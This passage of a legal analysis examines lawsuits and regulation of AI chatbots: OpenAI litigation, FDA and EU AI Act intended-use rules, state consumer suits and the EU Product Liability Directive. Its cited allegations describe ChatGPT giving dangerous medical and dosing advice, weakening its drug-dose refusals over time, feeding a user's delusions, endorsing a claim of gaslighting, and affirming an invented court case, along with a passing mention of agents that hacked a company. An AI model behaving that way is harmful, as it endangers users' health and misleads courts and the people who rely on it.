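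The two estates rely on many of the same conversations, but OpenAI's terms should affect them differently. Soelberg was the user, so OpenAI can argue that he accepted the risk, broke its rules and was largely to blame. His mother neither accepted the terms nor misused ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot reduce her estate's award by blaming her for how he used it, though it can still argue to the jury that he caused her death.

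OpenAI makes a related argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow argues that free speech does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

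OpenAI's policies prohibit using a chatbot to plan violence, so the company surely foresaw that some user among hundreds of millions might do it. That is different from having reason to suspect a particular man, and the widow's case will be much stronger if his messages gave OpenAI such a reason.

In another case, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her and that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and a judge ordered the company to keep it blocked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was an emergency measure to protect her, and the judge did not decide whether OpenAI had caused her any harm.

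The table separates the main rulings by what the court decided.

| Date | Case | Ruling | What kind of ruling it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | *Walters v. OpenAI* | OpenAI won the defamation claim | Liability |
| May 2025 | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Most claims could continue; the parties later settled | Whether the allegations could support a claim |
| 3 February 2026 | *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | 12 suits would proceed together | Procedure |
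| 13 April 2026 | Suit by Soelberg's estate | The federal case could continue beside the state case | Procedure |
| 13 April 2026 | Stalking suit | OpenAI had to keep an account blocked until 6 May | Temporary protection |

*Walters* suggests that warnings may help developers more once there is evidence about what the user saw and believed. OpenAI relied on its warnings when it first asked the court to dismiss the case, but the court refused in January 2024, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reported. The judge counted the warnings in OpenAI's favour 16 months later, after seeing the full record.

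### Medical advice

In the suicide cases, OpenAI can cite its rules against using ChatGPT for self-harm, but it is less clear what rule a user breaks by asking about a symptom.

In *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in California in July 2026, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He would have to prove that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the clot or made it less serious.

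Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of an overdose in May 2025, and his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, is suing. SFGate reported in January 2026 that he had asked ChatGPT about drugs for about 18 months, and that it first refused to help him with doses but later gave him advice. If that account is right, it suggests that a safeguard existed but became less reliable over many conversations.

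Some families also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy make this claim in a later suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive.

A plaintiff could use a licensing law to argue negligence per se. In California, the plaintiff must show that the defendant broke a law, that the violation caused the injury, and that the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury and to protect people like the plaintiff. The court then presumes that the defendant was negligent, but the defendant can try to rebut this. If the argument succeeded, the plaintiff would not need experts to describe how a careful chatbot developer behaves.

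Causation is the weak point, because ChatGPT's lack of a licence did not make a tapering schedule dangerous. A licensed doctor could have written the same one. New York's highest court used this reasoning in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), where it held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence did not show that he had treated a patient carelessly. New York's legislature later changed the rule for medicine, so courts in other states have examples of either rule. Those courts would also have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a question.

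OpenAI responds to such claims by saying that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, which is true and which many users know. But because OpenAI invites people to connect their medical records and ask about their test results, it will find it harder to argue that users should have ignored the answers. Its response is more persuasive when ChatGPT has given someone a drug schedule than when it has explained a cholesterol result, because OpenAI says that its health features are not for treatment.

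### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In a complaint filed in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) alleges that ChatGPT gave legal advice to Graciela Dela Torre and helped her flood the company with baseless court filings.

Dela Torre had settled a claim for disability benefits in January 2024 and agreed not to sue over it again. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, and he said she couldn't. Nippon alleges that she gave his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed him and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

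A judge denied that motion in February 2025, finding that second thoughts were not a valid reason to reopen a settled lawsuit. Dela Torre then added Nippon to another suit, in which she had made 44 motions, demands and other filings by the time of Nippon's complaint. Nippon alleges that she drafted all of them with ChatGPT's help and that they served no legitimate purpose. It puts its costs at about $300,000 and also wants $10 million in punitive damages.

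One document cited a 2013 federal decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that does not exist. When Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about the decision, ChatGPT summarised it as if it were real. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 2011, also about arbitration, so the model may have attached a false citation to a name in its training data.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the courts, and practising law without a licence. To prove inducement, Nippon must show that a valid contract existed, that OpenAI knew about it and intentionally caused her to break it without justification, and that Nippon suffered a loss.

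In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is a tool that "advances access to justice" and cannot have the knowledge or intent that these claims require. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal work while calling it a system that predicts words. But the two positions are compatible, because something with no intentions, such as a book of legal forms, can still be very useful to someone without a lawyer.

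Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and monitored the chats. It later cited OpenAI's report on AI agents that hacked another company. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon considers inconsistent with calling ChatGPT a text predictor. But a model's persistence in a security test does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's settlement. A court may also doubt that automated monitoring of an enormous number of conversations counts as knowledge of one contract.

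Nippon's own dates weaken its claim of inducement. Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and Nippon says she began using ChatGPT for legal help on about 7 January. ChatGPT may have encouraged her, but she already had the idea. Nippon has a stronger argument that she could not have produced so many filings without help.

The licensing claim has a different difficulty. People may represent themselves in court, but an unlicensed friend may not do their legal work, and Kalish thinks a friend who did what ChatGPT did would clearly break the law. Illinois has a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon relied on an older law about unlicensed persons, which fits a software company less well. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

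### When OpenAI changed its rule on legal advice

OpenAI's ban on tailored legal advice dates from 29 October 2025. Nippon gives that date twice in its complaint, and it matches the changelog in OpenAI's usage policy. Some commentators on *Nippon Life* mistakenly date the ban to October 2024.

Every filing for which Nippon gives a date came before OpenAI's rule took effect, so OpenAI can hardly call it misuse when Dela Torre did something its terms did not yet forbid. If OpenAI had introduced the rule in October 2024, it could say that she was breaking its terms from the start.

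Nippon also alleges that OpenAI had no earlier rule against users getting legal advice from ChatGPT. This is roughly right for ordinary users, but OpenAI did have rules for people who offered advice to others. In March 2023 it already prohibited "offering tailored legal advice" without a qualified person's review, and from January 2024 it had a similar rule for developers building on its models. OpenAI had therefore considered the danger of legal advice long before Dela Torre used ChatGPT.

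### A restriction as a shield and as an admission

Nippon argues that the October 2025 change shows OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT for legal help and waited too long to forbid it. But Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove that the defendant was at fault or sold a defective product. Otherwise companies would have a reason not to fix dangers after an accident. Nippon could still use the change for other purposes, such as showing that a ban was feasible if OpenAI denied that one was.

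California's state courts admit such evidence more readily. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that California's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability. The Raine family might therefore be able to tell a jury about the parental controls that OpenAI announced after they sued. This is another reason the product question matters, because the state's rule would exclude the same evidence if it were offered to prove negligence.

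Neither rule covers a restriction that existed before the injury, so plaintiffs can use such a restriction as evidence of what the developer foresaw. Developers can fairly object that if every warning counts against the company that wrote it, cautious companies are worse off than careless ones that publish nothing. A list of forbidden uses may also be so long that it shows little about what the developer thought was likely.

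A restriction should not count for much as a defence if the developer had good reason to think that people ignored it. Writing "not for medical advice" takes almost no effort, while making a model consistently refuse dangerous requests may take a great deal. If courts accepted the written restriction as a complete defence, developers would have less reason to build the safeguard.

The most useful evidence is probably what a developer did about forbidden uses it knew of. A developer that trains its model to refuse a forbidden use and suspends people who persist can present the restriction as part of a serious effort to prevent that use. It is in a much worse position, even with identical terms, if its systems flagged hundreds of messages and let the conversation continue.

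### The misuse defence after November 2026

OpenAI lost one possible argument when it narrowed its advice rule to cover only builders, because someone like the pastor, who asks about his own symptoms, does not break the new rule. OpenAI can still cite its disclaimer against relying on ChatGPT in place of professional advice, but the disclaimer does not forbid any use, so it supports the arguments about warnings and shared fault better than the one about misuse.

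The new rule does not settle older cases, because courts would normally look at the terms in force when the person used ChatGPT. For conversations between October 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI could argue that the previous wording covered users who sought medical advice for themselves. But that wording was unclear, and under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, courts should interpret an uncertain term against the party that caused the uncertainty, which would usually be OpenAI. The rules on self-harm and users' ages that OpenAI cites in *Raine* are separate from the advice rule.

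The defence changes when a business has broken the rule. Suppose a start-up sells a chatbot for people with chest pain, with no doctor involved, and the chatbot tells a woman having a heart attack to rest. The start-up has clearly broken OpenAI's policy, but the woman has not misused anything, so OpenAI would have to blame the start-up instead of her.

How much this saves OpenAI depends on the legal claim. For example, a jury might award her $1 million for medical bills and lost earnings and $2 million for pain and suffering, and put 25% of the fault on OpenAI and 75% on the start-up, which has no money. In a California negligence case, OpenAI could have to pay the whole $1 million but only a quarter of the $2 million, or $1.5 million in total. If the chatbot is a single defective product and both companies are in its supply chain, California courts generally hold each company responsible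 for the full amount, so OpenAI could owe $3 million.

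## How regulators decide what a model is for

Courts usually consider a developer's restrictions after someone has been hurt. Regulators can act earlier, but they often have to decide first what a product is for, because that determines which rules apply. They infer the product's use from the developer's description and advertising and from the product's design. This inferred use is called the product's intended purpose, or its intended use in American device law.

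### The FDA's test of intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Under eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a product's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design and how a company distributes it can show that intent.

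If a company knows that customers use its product for a purpose it has never advertised, the FDA may also take this as evidence that the company intends that use. But for devices the FDA has already authorised or exempted from review, it won't infer a new intended use solely because the company knows that health professionals use the device that way.

A general chatbot has no such authorisation, and most people who ask it about symptoms are not health professionals, so the exception would not help its developer. OpenAI publishes figures on how many people ask these questions, so it could hardly deny knowing about them. A disclaimer such as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is still evidence in the developer's favour, but the FDA can weigh it against the other evidence.

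### Software for doctors and software for patients

Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
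- It works with medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers fails the third condition. Suppose a program reads a potassium result and suggests changes to a patient's blood pressure tablets. It may not be a device if it gives a doctor several options and explains each one, but it is a device if it gives the same suggestions to the patient. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software for patients.

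The fourth condition rules out urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason, which is consistent with the experiments on human review. It would not regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it would regulate one that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours.

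Language models may have difficulty with this condition even when there is plenty of time. The FDA recommends telling doctors how the software was developed, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. A model can write a fluent justification for any recommendation, but the justification may not reflect how the model arrived at the recommendation.

The FDA has otherwise become more lenient. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links this change, and a similar loosening for wellness products, to the administration's deregulation policy.

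Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies that want the lenient treatment for wellness products to avoid referring to specific diseases in their labels and marketing. The product's function also matters, as JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* points out. A chatbot sold as a sleep coach can suggest an earlier bedtime, but telling a user that his snoring means he has sleep apnoea is much closer to diagnosis, however the product is labelled.

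### Where general and health chatbots fall

The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for the agency's advisers, states that general-purpose models are not usually meant for a specific medical use. A product built on one can still be a medical device, particularly if it gives laypeople a diagnosis or treatment recommendation based on their own details. A start-up that sells a chatbot for people with chest pain would probably be making a device, while the company that trained the underlying model would not.

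ChatGPT is harder to classify because it is a finished product as well as a way to use a model. OpenAI offers it for almost anything, which suggests that it has no particular medical purpose, but its health features suggest that it does. Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, McCarty (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that generative AI had so far largely escaped FDA oversight and that the new product could change this.

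A generative product can also take on a medical function during a conversation. The FDA gives the example of an app that tells people whether a herb and a drug they enter are known to interact. The agency generally leaves such apps alone because the risk is low. A generative version might recommend a different herb and drug, which its maker never intended, or invent an interaction.

The FDA appears not to have taken enforcement action against any general-purpose chatbot. In January 2026, then-commissioner Marty Makary said software could simply provide information without FDA regulation. This makes sense for a chatbot that explains what potassium does, but less for one that tells a particular patient whether to stop taking her tablets.

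The FDA asked for public comments on generative AI in August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's discussion paper would rate the risk of a software function by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. These factors closely resemble reliance and consequence, which distinguish a parent's question about berries from a novelist's.

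According to the FDA's announcement, the paper also proposes a competence test loosely modelled on doctors' training, in which a device would pass benchmarks and then a clinical check. The paper does not settle which chatbot functions are devices. The maker of a finished device would have to evaluate it even if another company supplied the model. Covington notes that model developers could choose to file information with the FDA for device makers to cite.

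The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, so the existing tests still apply. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October.

### A cleared device that manages insulin

At least one patient-facing language model has passed FDA review. The agency cleared UpDoc, prescription software for managing insulin, on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company announced the clearance six months later and described the product as the first of its kind.

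IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* explains that in the device the FDA cleared, a conversational agent records the patient's blood sugar, meals and symptoms, and a separate component carries out dosing instructions that a physician has set. The agent could still get a reading wrong, but it does not set the dosing rules.

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. That is hard to reconcile with the clearance unless the dosing component, which carries most of the risk, is not generative.

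### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems largely according to their intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, other statements and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. It may be the developer of the underlying model or a firm that builds on that model.

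Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An example would be a recruiter who pastes 200 CVs into a general writing assistant and asks for the best five.

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A system is also high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product. Many medical devices are in this group. Foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk, but once a system is high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

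American device law seems stricter than EU law on this point, at least on paper. The FDA can treat a company's knowledge of an unadvertised use as evidence of intent, while the EU definition of intended purpose depends on what the provider has said and written.

Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, document how the system works, design it for human oversight and have it assessed before selling it. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

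### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

A general model becomes part of a high-risk system when someone offers or uses it for a high-risk purpose. If a software firm uses such a model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider of that tool. The model's developer has separate duties under Article 53, including giving the firm documentation of the model's capabilities, limits and usage policy.

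Under Article 25, a deployer or another company can also become the provider of a system someone else made. This happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The table applies these rules to hiring.

| What happens | Who is probably the provider |
|---|---|
| A software firm sells a tool for ranking applicants, built on a general model | The software firm |
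| A recruitment agency sells that tool under the agency's own name | The agency |
| An employer ranks applicants with a general chatbot whose terms forbid it | The employer |
| An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot that its developer advertises for this | The chatbot's developer |

In the second case, the agency and the software firm can divide the duties differently by contract. The third case is the most awkward for a small employer, which may think of itself as an ordinary customer but would have to document and assess a system it did not build.

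Article 6(3) exempts narrow procedural tasks from the high-risk category, so a tool that only converts CVs into a standard layout would probably be exempt. A tool that ranks applicants on their personal characteristics would not qualify, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

### What a developer gains by excluding high-risk uses

A developer that clearly excludes high-risk uses can keep its product out of the high-risk category and avoid the duties attached to that category. A customer that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider.

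Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one and supply the information and technical access it needs. That duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer in the third row would therefore have to comply with the rules but could not use Article 25(2) to demand the help it needs.

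This arrangement is defensible because a developer cannot assess every use its customers might find, and a customer who breaks a clear rule has chosen the risk. But the exclusion puts the duties on the party that knows least about the model. An employer would have to choose a different product to comply, and if it was careless, it might never learn that it had become a provider.

The exclusion is useful only if the developer's marketing is consistent with it. The definition of intended purpose includes promotional materials, so a company that bans use for hiring in its terms but advertises a "recruiting assistant" would find it hard to deny that hiring is an intended purpose.

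A tool that ranks applicants remains high-risk under the Act even when a human reviews its output. Usage policies that permit hiring with human review, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do, may therefore not count as excluding high-risk use. In that case, the developer may have to help a customer that becomes a provider. An employer could also argue that the developer is still the provider, because the policy already allowed hiring and the employer never changed the chatbot's purpose. Courts and regulators have not yet settled this.

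### Language models in industrial control

Nine cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have advised factories and utilities on which tasks suit a language model. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, mainly because the models can hallucinate.

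An industrial site can be described as a series of levels, from sensors and motors at the bottom to business networks at the top. Conventional machine learning is already common near the bottom, for example to spot a generator that is starting to fail. Language models are usually used at the top, often on data exported from the plant.

A water company could follow this advice by letting a model draft a maintenance schedule from last month's pump data, but not decide when to shut a pump down. The plant would send the data out through a one-way connection, so nobody could reach the pumps through the model's system. If the company used another kind of AI to control equipment, it would keep a person involved and have a way to return to manual or conventional control.

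CISA and the other agencies also want operators to ask suppliers where their equipment contains AI and to insist on being able to disable it. Otherwise an operator might install a controller that contains a language model without realising that the agencies' advice applies to it.

The advice is voluntary, so it would not by itself stop the water company from connecting a model to its pumps. In Europe, the AI Act will be stricter from December 2027, because its Annex III covers safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

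### State suits over claims of safety

Consumer protection laws apply to what a company tells the public about any product, including one that is not a medical device. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under such a law on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida also claims that the marketing and sale of ChatGPT are a public nuisance. It wants damages, refunds and civil penalties, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

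Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed similar suits on 14 October, each in its own courts. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI makes unfounded claims of safety, and a parallel charge is that it falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The alleged harms range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice.

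OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the charge about the remaining teenagers. The states have not yet proved their allegations.

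These suits avoid some difficulties that injured users and their families face. A state enforcing a deception law generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, but it doesn't usually have to prove that a particular answer caused a death. The state also never accepted OpenAI's terms, so it is not bound by the liability cap or the arbitration clause.

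The wording of each claim will matter. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, Florida cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and LinkedIn advertisements telling parents that "always-on teen safety protections" are built into ChatGPT. OpenAI can argue that the first is an aspiration too general to test. The second is a factual claim about a feature, so the state can check whether the protections were always on.

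Florida also challenges ChatGPT's reliability by citing research that found errors or misrepresentations in about 45% of chatbot answers about the news. This supports the charge only indirectly, because the research covered several chatbots and a model that misreports the news may still explain a blood test correctly.

### Why fine print rarely rescues a headline claim

OpenAI will probably cite its warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes. But under American law, whether a promotion is deceptive depends on the overall impression it creates, so an accurate disclosure does not always help.

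The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, established this in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2006. The defendants had posted businesses and individuals cheques, usually for $3.50, that looked like refunds or rebates. Under the small print on the back, anyone who cashed one agreed to pay for internet access, and the monthly charge then appeared on their phone bill. At least 225,000 people and businesses cashed the cheques, but fewer than 1% ever used the service.

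The defendants argued that the truthful small print made the mailing lawful. The court disagreed, holding that a promotion can mislead through its overall impression even if it contains truthful disclosures. It relied partly on how few customers had used the service, because people who knowingly buy internet access generally go online.

A disclosure can add detail to a headline claim but cannot reverse it. "Can make mistakes" is a fair qualification of "helps you understand your test results", especially if it appears beside the answer. It would be a much weaker qualification of "safe for teenagers", because parents would not take a warning about factual errors to mean that the chatbot might discuss methods of suicide with their child. OpenAI's warnings are easier to find than print on the back of a cheque, so the comparison partly favours OpenAI.

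The FTC has also examined claims about AI. In February 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

### Chatbots that act as therapists, doctors or lawyers

States license doctors, lawyers and therapists, and several now apply the same idea to chatbots. Some of their laws restrict what a chatbot does, others what its developer designed it to do, and others what it claims to be.

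Illinois has restricted the use of AI in therapy since August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation. Self-help material is exempt if it does not purport to be therapy, so it is unclear whether the law covers a general chatbot that people talk to about their troubles.

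Nevada's 2025 law applies to AI systems specifically programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. It also prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide such care. The first provision probably doesn't cover a general chatbot, but the chatbot's developer can violate the second by advertising it as a therapist.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products and their advertising from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing the care. A chatbot called "Dr Anna" would likely violate the law, but it might be allowed to give the same advice under the name "HealthHelper".

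New York's Senate Bill 7263 would go further than any of these. It would make a chatbot's operator liable for damages if the chatbot gave a substantive response that an unlicensed person could not give without committing a crime under the state's licensing laws. The bill covers medicine, nursing, psychology, engineering, law and several other professions. Operators could not avoid liability merely by telling people that they were talking to a machine. The bill excludes developers that license their technology to an operator, so a hospital would be responsible for its own chatbot, while OpenAI would be responsible for ChatGPT, which it runs itself.

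A Senate committee approved the bill in February 2026, when it still needed votes in both chambers and the governor's signature. If it doesn't pass by the end of the year, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new session.

The bill's strength is that it applies according to what the chatbot does, so an operator can't avoid it with a disclaimer. But the line between legal information and legal advice is often unclear. A cautious operator might block every question about evictions, including those from tenants who can't afford a lawyer.

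The FDA's advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for treating major depression and recommended randomised trials with long follow-up, Mondaq reports. They also warned that people might use such a device for untested purposes. Under this approach, a chatbot could treat patients once its maker had shown that it worked.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In January 2026, *Politico* reported that Utah had let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The list excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI can issue them alone.

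A second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. According to *Becker's Hospital Review*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

This kind of staged review is good at finding common errors. If Nolla's AI makes a serious mistake for one patient in 100, the chance that 500 patients would include no such mistake is less than 1%, so an attentive physician would almost certainly notice the problem. If the rate is one in 1,000, that chance is about 61%. The short list of topical treatments limits the harm from rare mistakes, because a mistake with an acne cream is usually much less dangerous than one with insulin.

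Utah's approval has a limited legal effect. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to soften particular state rules for a pilot, for example by reducing fines or giving the company time to correct a violation. The company must still obey all other state rules. The FDA, not the state, decides whether prescribing software is a medical device, and software that chooses a patient's treatment looks very much like one.

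An injured patient could therefore presumably still sue under ordinary injury law. An AI cannot be a defendant, so the patient would have to sue Doctronic or a physician. *Politico* reported that the company had bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI and holds it to the same level of responsibility as a doctor, so the insurer may pay a successful claim.

The more likely defendant may change from the physician to the company during the pilot. If Nolla's 40th patient has a bad reaction to an unsuitable cream, the physician who approved the prescription may have been negligent. By the 4,000th patient, there may be no physician who saw the prescription before the patient used the cream, so the company would be the obvious defendant.

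## Laws that assign responsibility whatever the terms say

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, a question on which American courts still disagree. The directive stops companies from using contracts to avoid paying the people their products injure, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. California has passed a much narrower law, and Congress has so far only considered bills.

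### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Liability is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Article 4 counts software as a product, and Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this applies whether the software runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud. OpenAI would therefore gain little in a European court by calling ChatGPT a service.

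Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of private data. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool has normally suffered none of these. The directive therefore covers safety-critical uses but leaves out many other high-stakes ones. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness with AI had caused harm, including discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

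The directive has no exception for creative uses. If a defective role-play app causes medically recognised depression in a teenager, its maker could be liable even if everyone knew the characters were invented.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one made, sells one under their own name or develops one for their own use. A hospital that builds its own dosing tool would probably count as a manufacturer. In Januschewsky's view, a tax adviser who only uses ChatGPT to draft letters to clients would not. Other rules still make the adviser responsible for the letters' content.

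The maker of a component, such as the language model inside an app, is also liable if a defect in the component makes the whole product defective. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can sue its importer or authorised representative as well. It is unclear who, if anyone, imports a model that customers use over the internet.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. If a start-up retrains a general model to recommend treatments, a developer whose terms forbid medical use can argue that it never agreed to the change and that the start-up alone should be liable. But the directive's definition of control also refers to the manufacturer's ability to supply software updates, which a developer has when it hosts the model on its own servers.

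Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist's free model should qualify, but a company that gives away a model's weights to attract paying customers may not, because giving a product away can still be commercial activity.

### Foreseeable use and the test of defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the developer presents the product. A ban on medical use is part of that presentation, along with the labels, design and instructions. But the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, whether the product can keep learning after launch, and the specific needs of its intended users.

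The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, count misuse as foreseeable use if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The articles themselves don't mention misuse. Under the recitals, a warning is also not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. Questions about medicines would probably count as foreseeable use of a chatbot, even if its terms forbid them.

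A developer may have a better argument that a wrong answer is information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

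An injured user would argue that the defect is in the chatbot's software, because the software produces the advice, whereas a newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote. No court has settled this question under the new directive, and it matters a great deal because most of what a chatbot produces is text.

### Evidence and presumptions

An injured user can show what answer a chatbot gave her but not how the developer tested the chatbot. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. The defendant can ask for evidence from her too, such as the rest of the conversation.

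A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court will presume some of this if she establishes certain facts.

| What is established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
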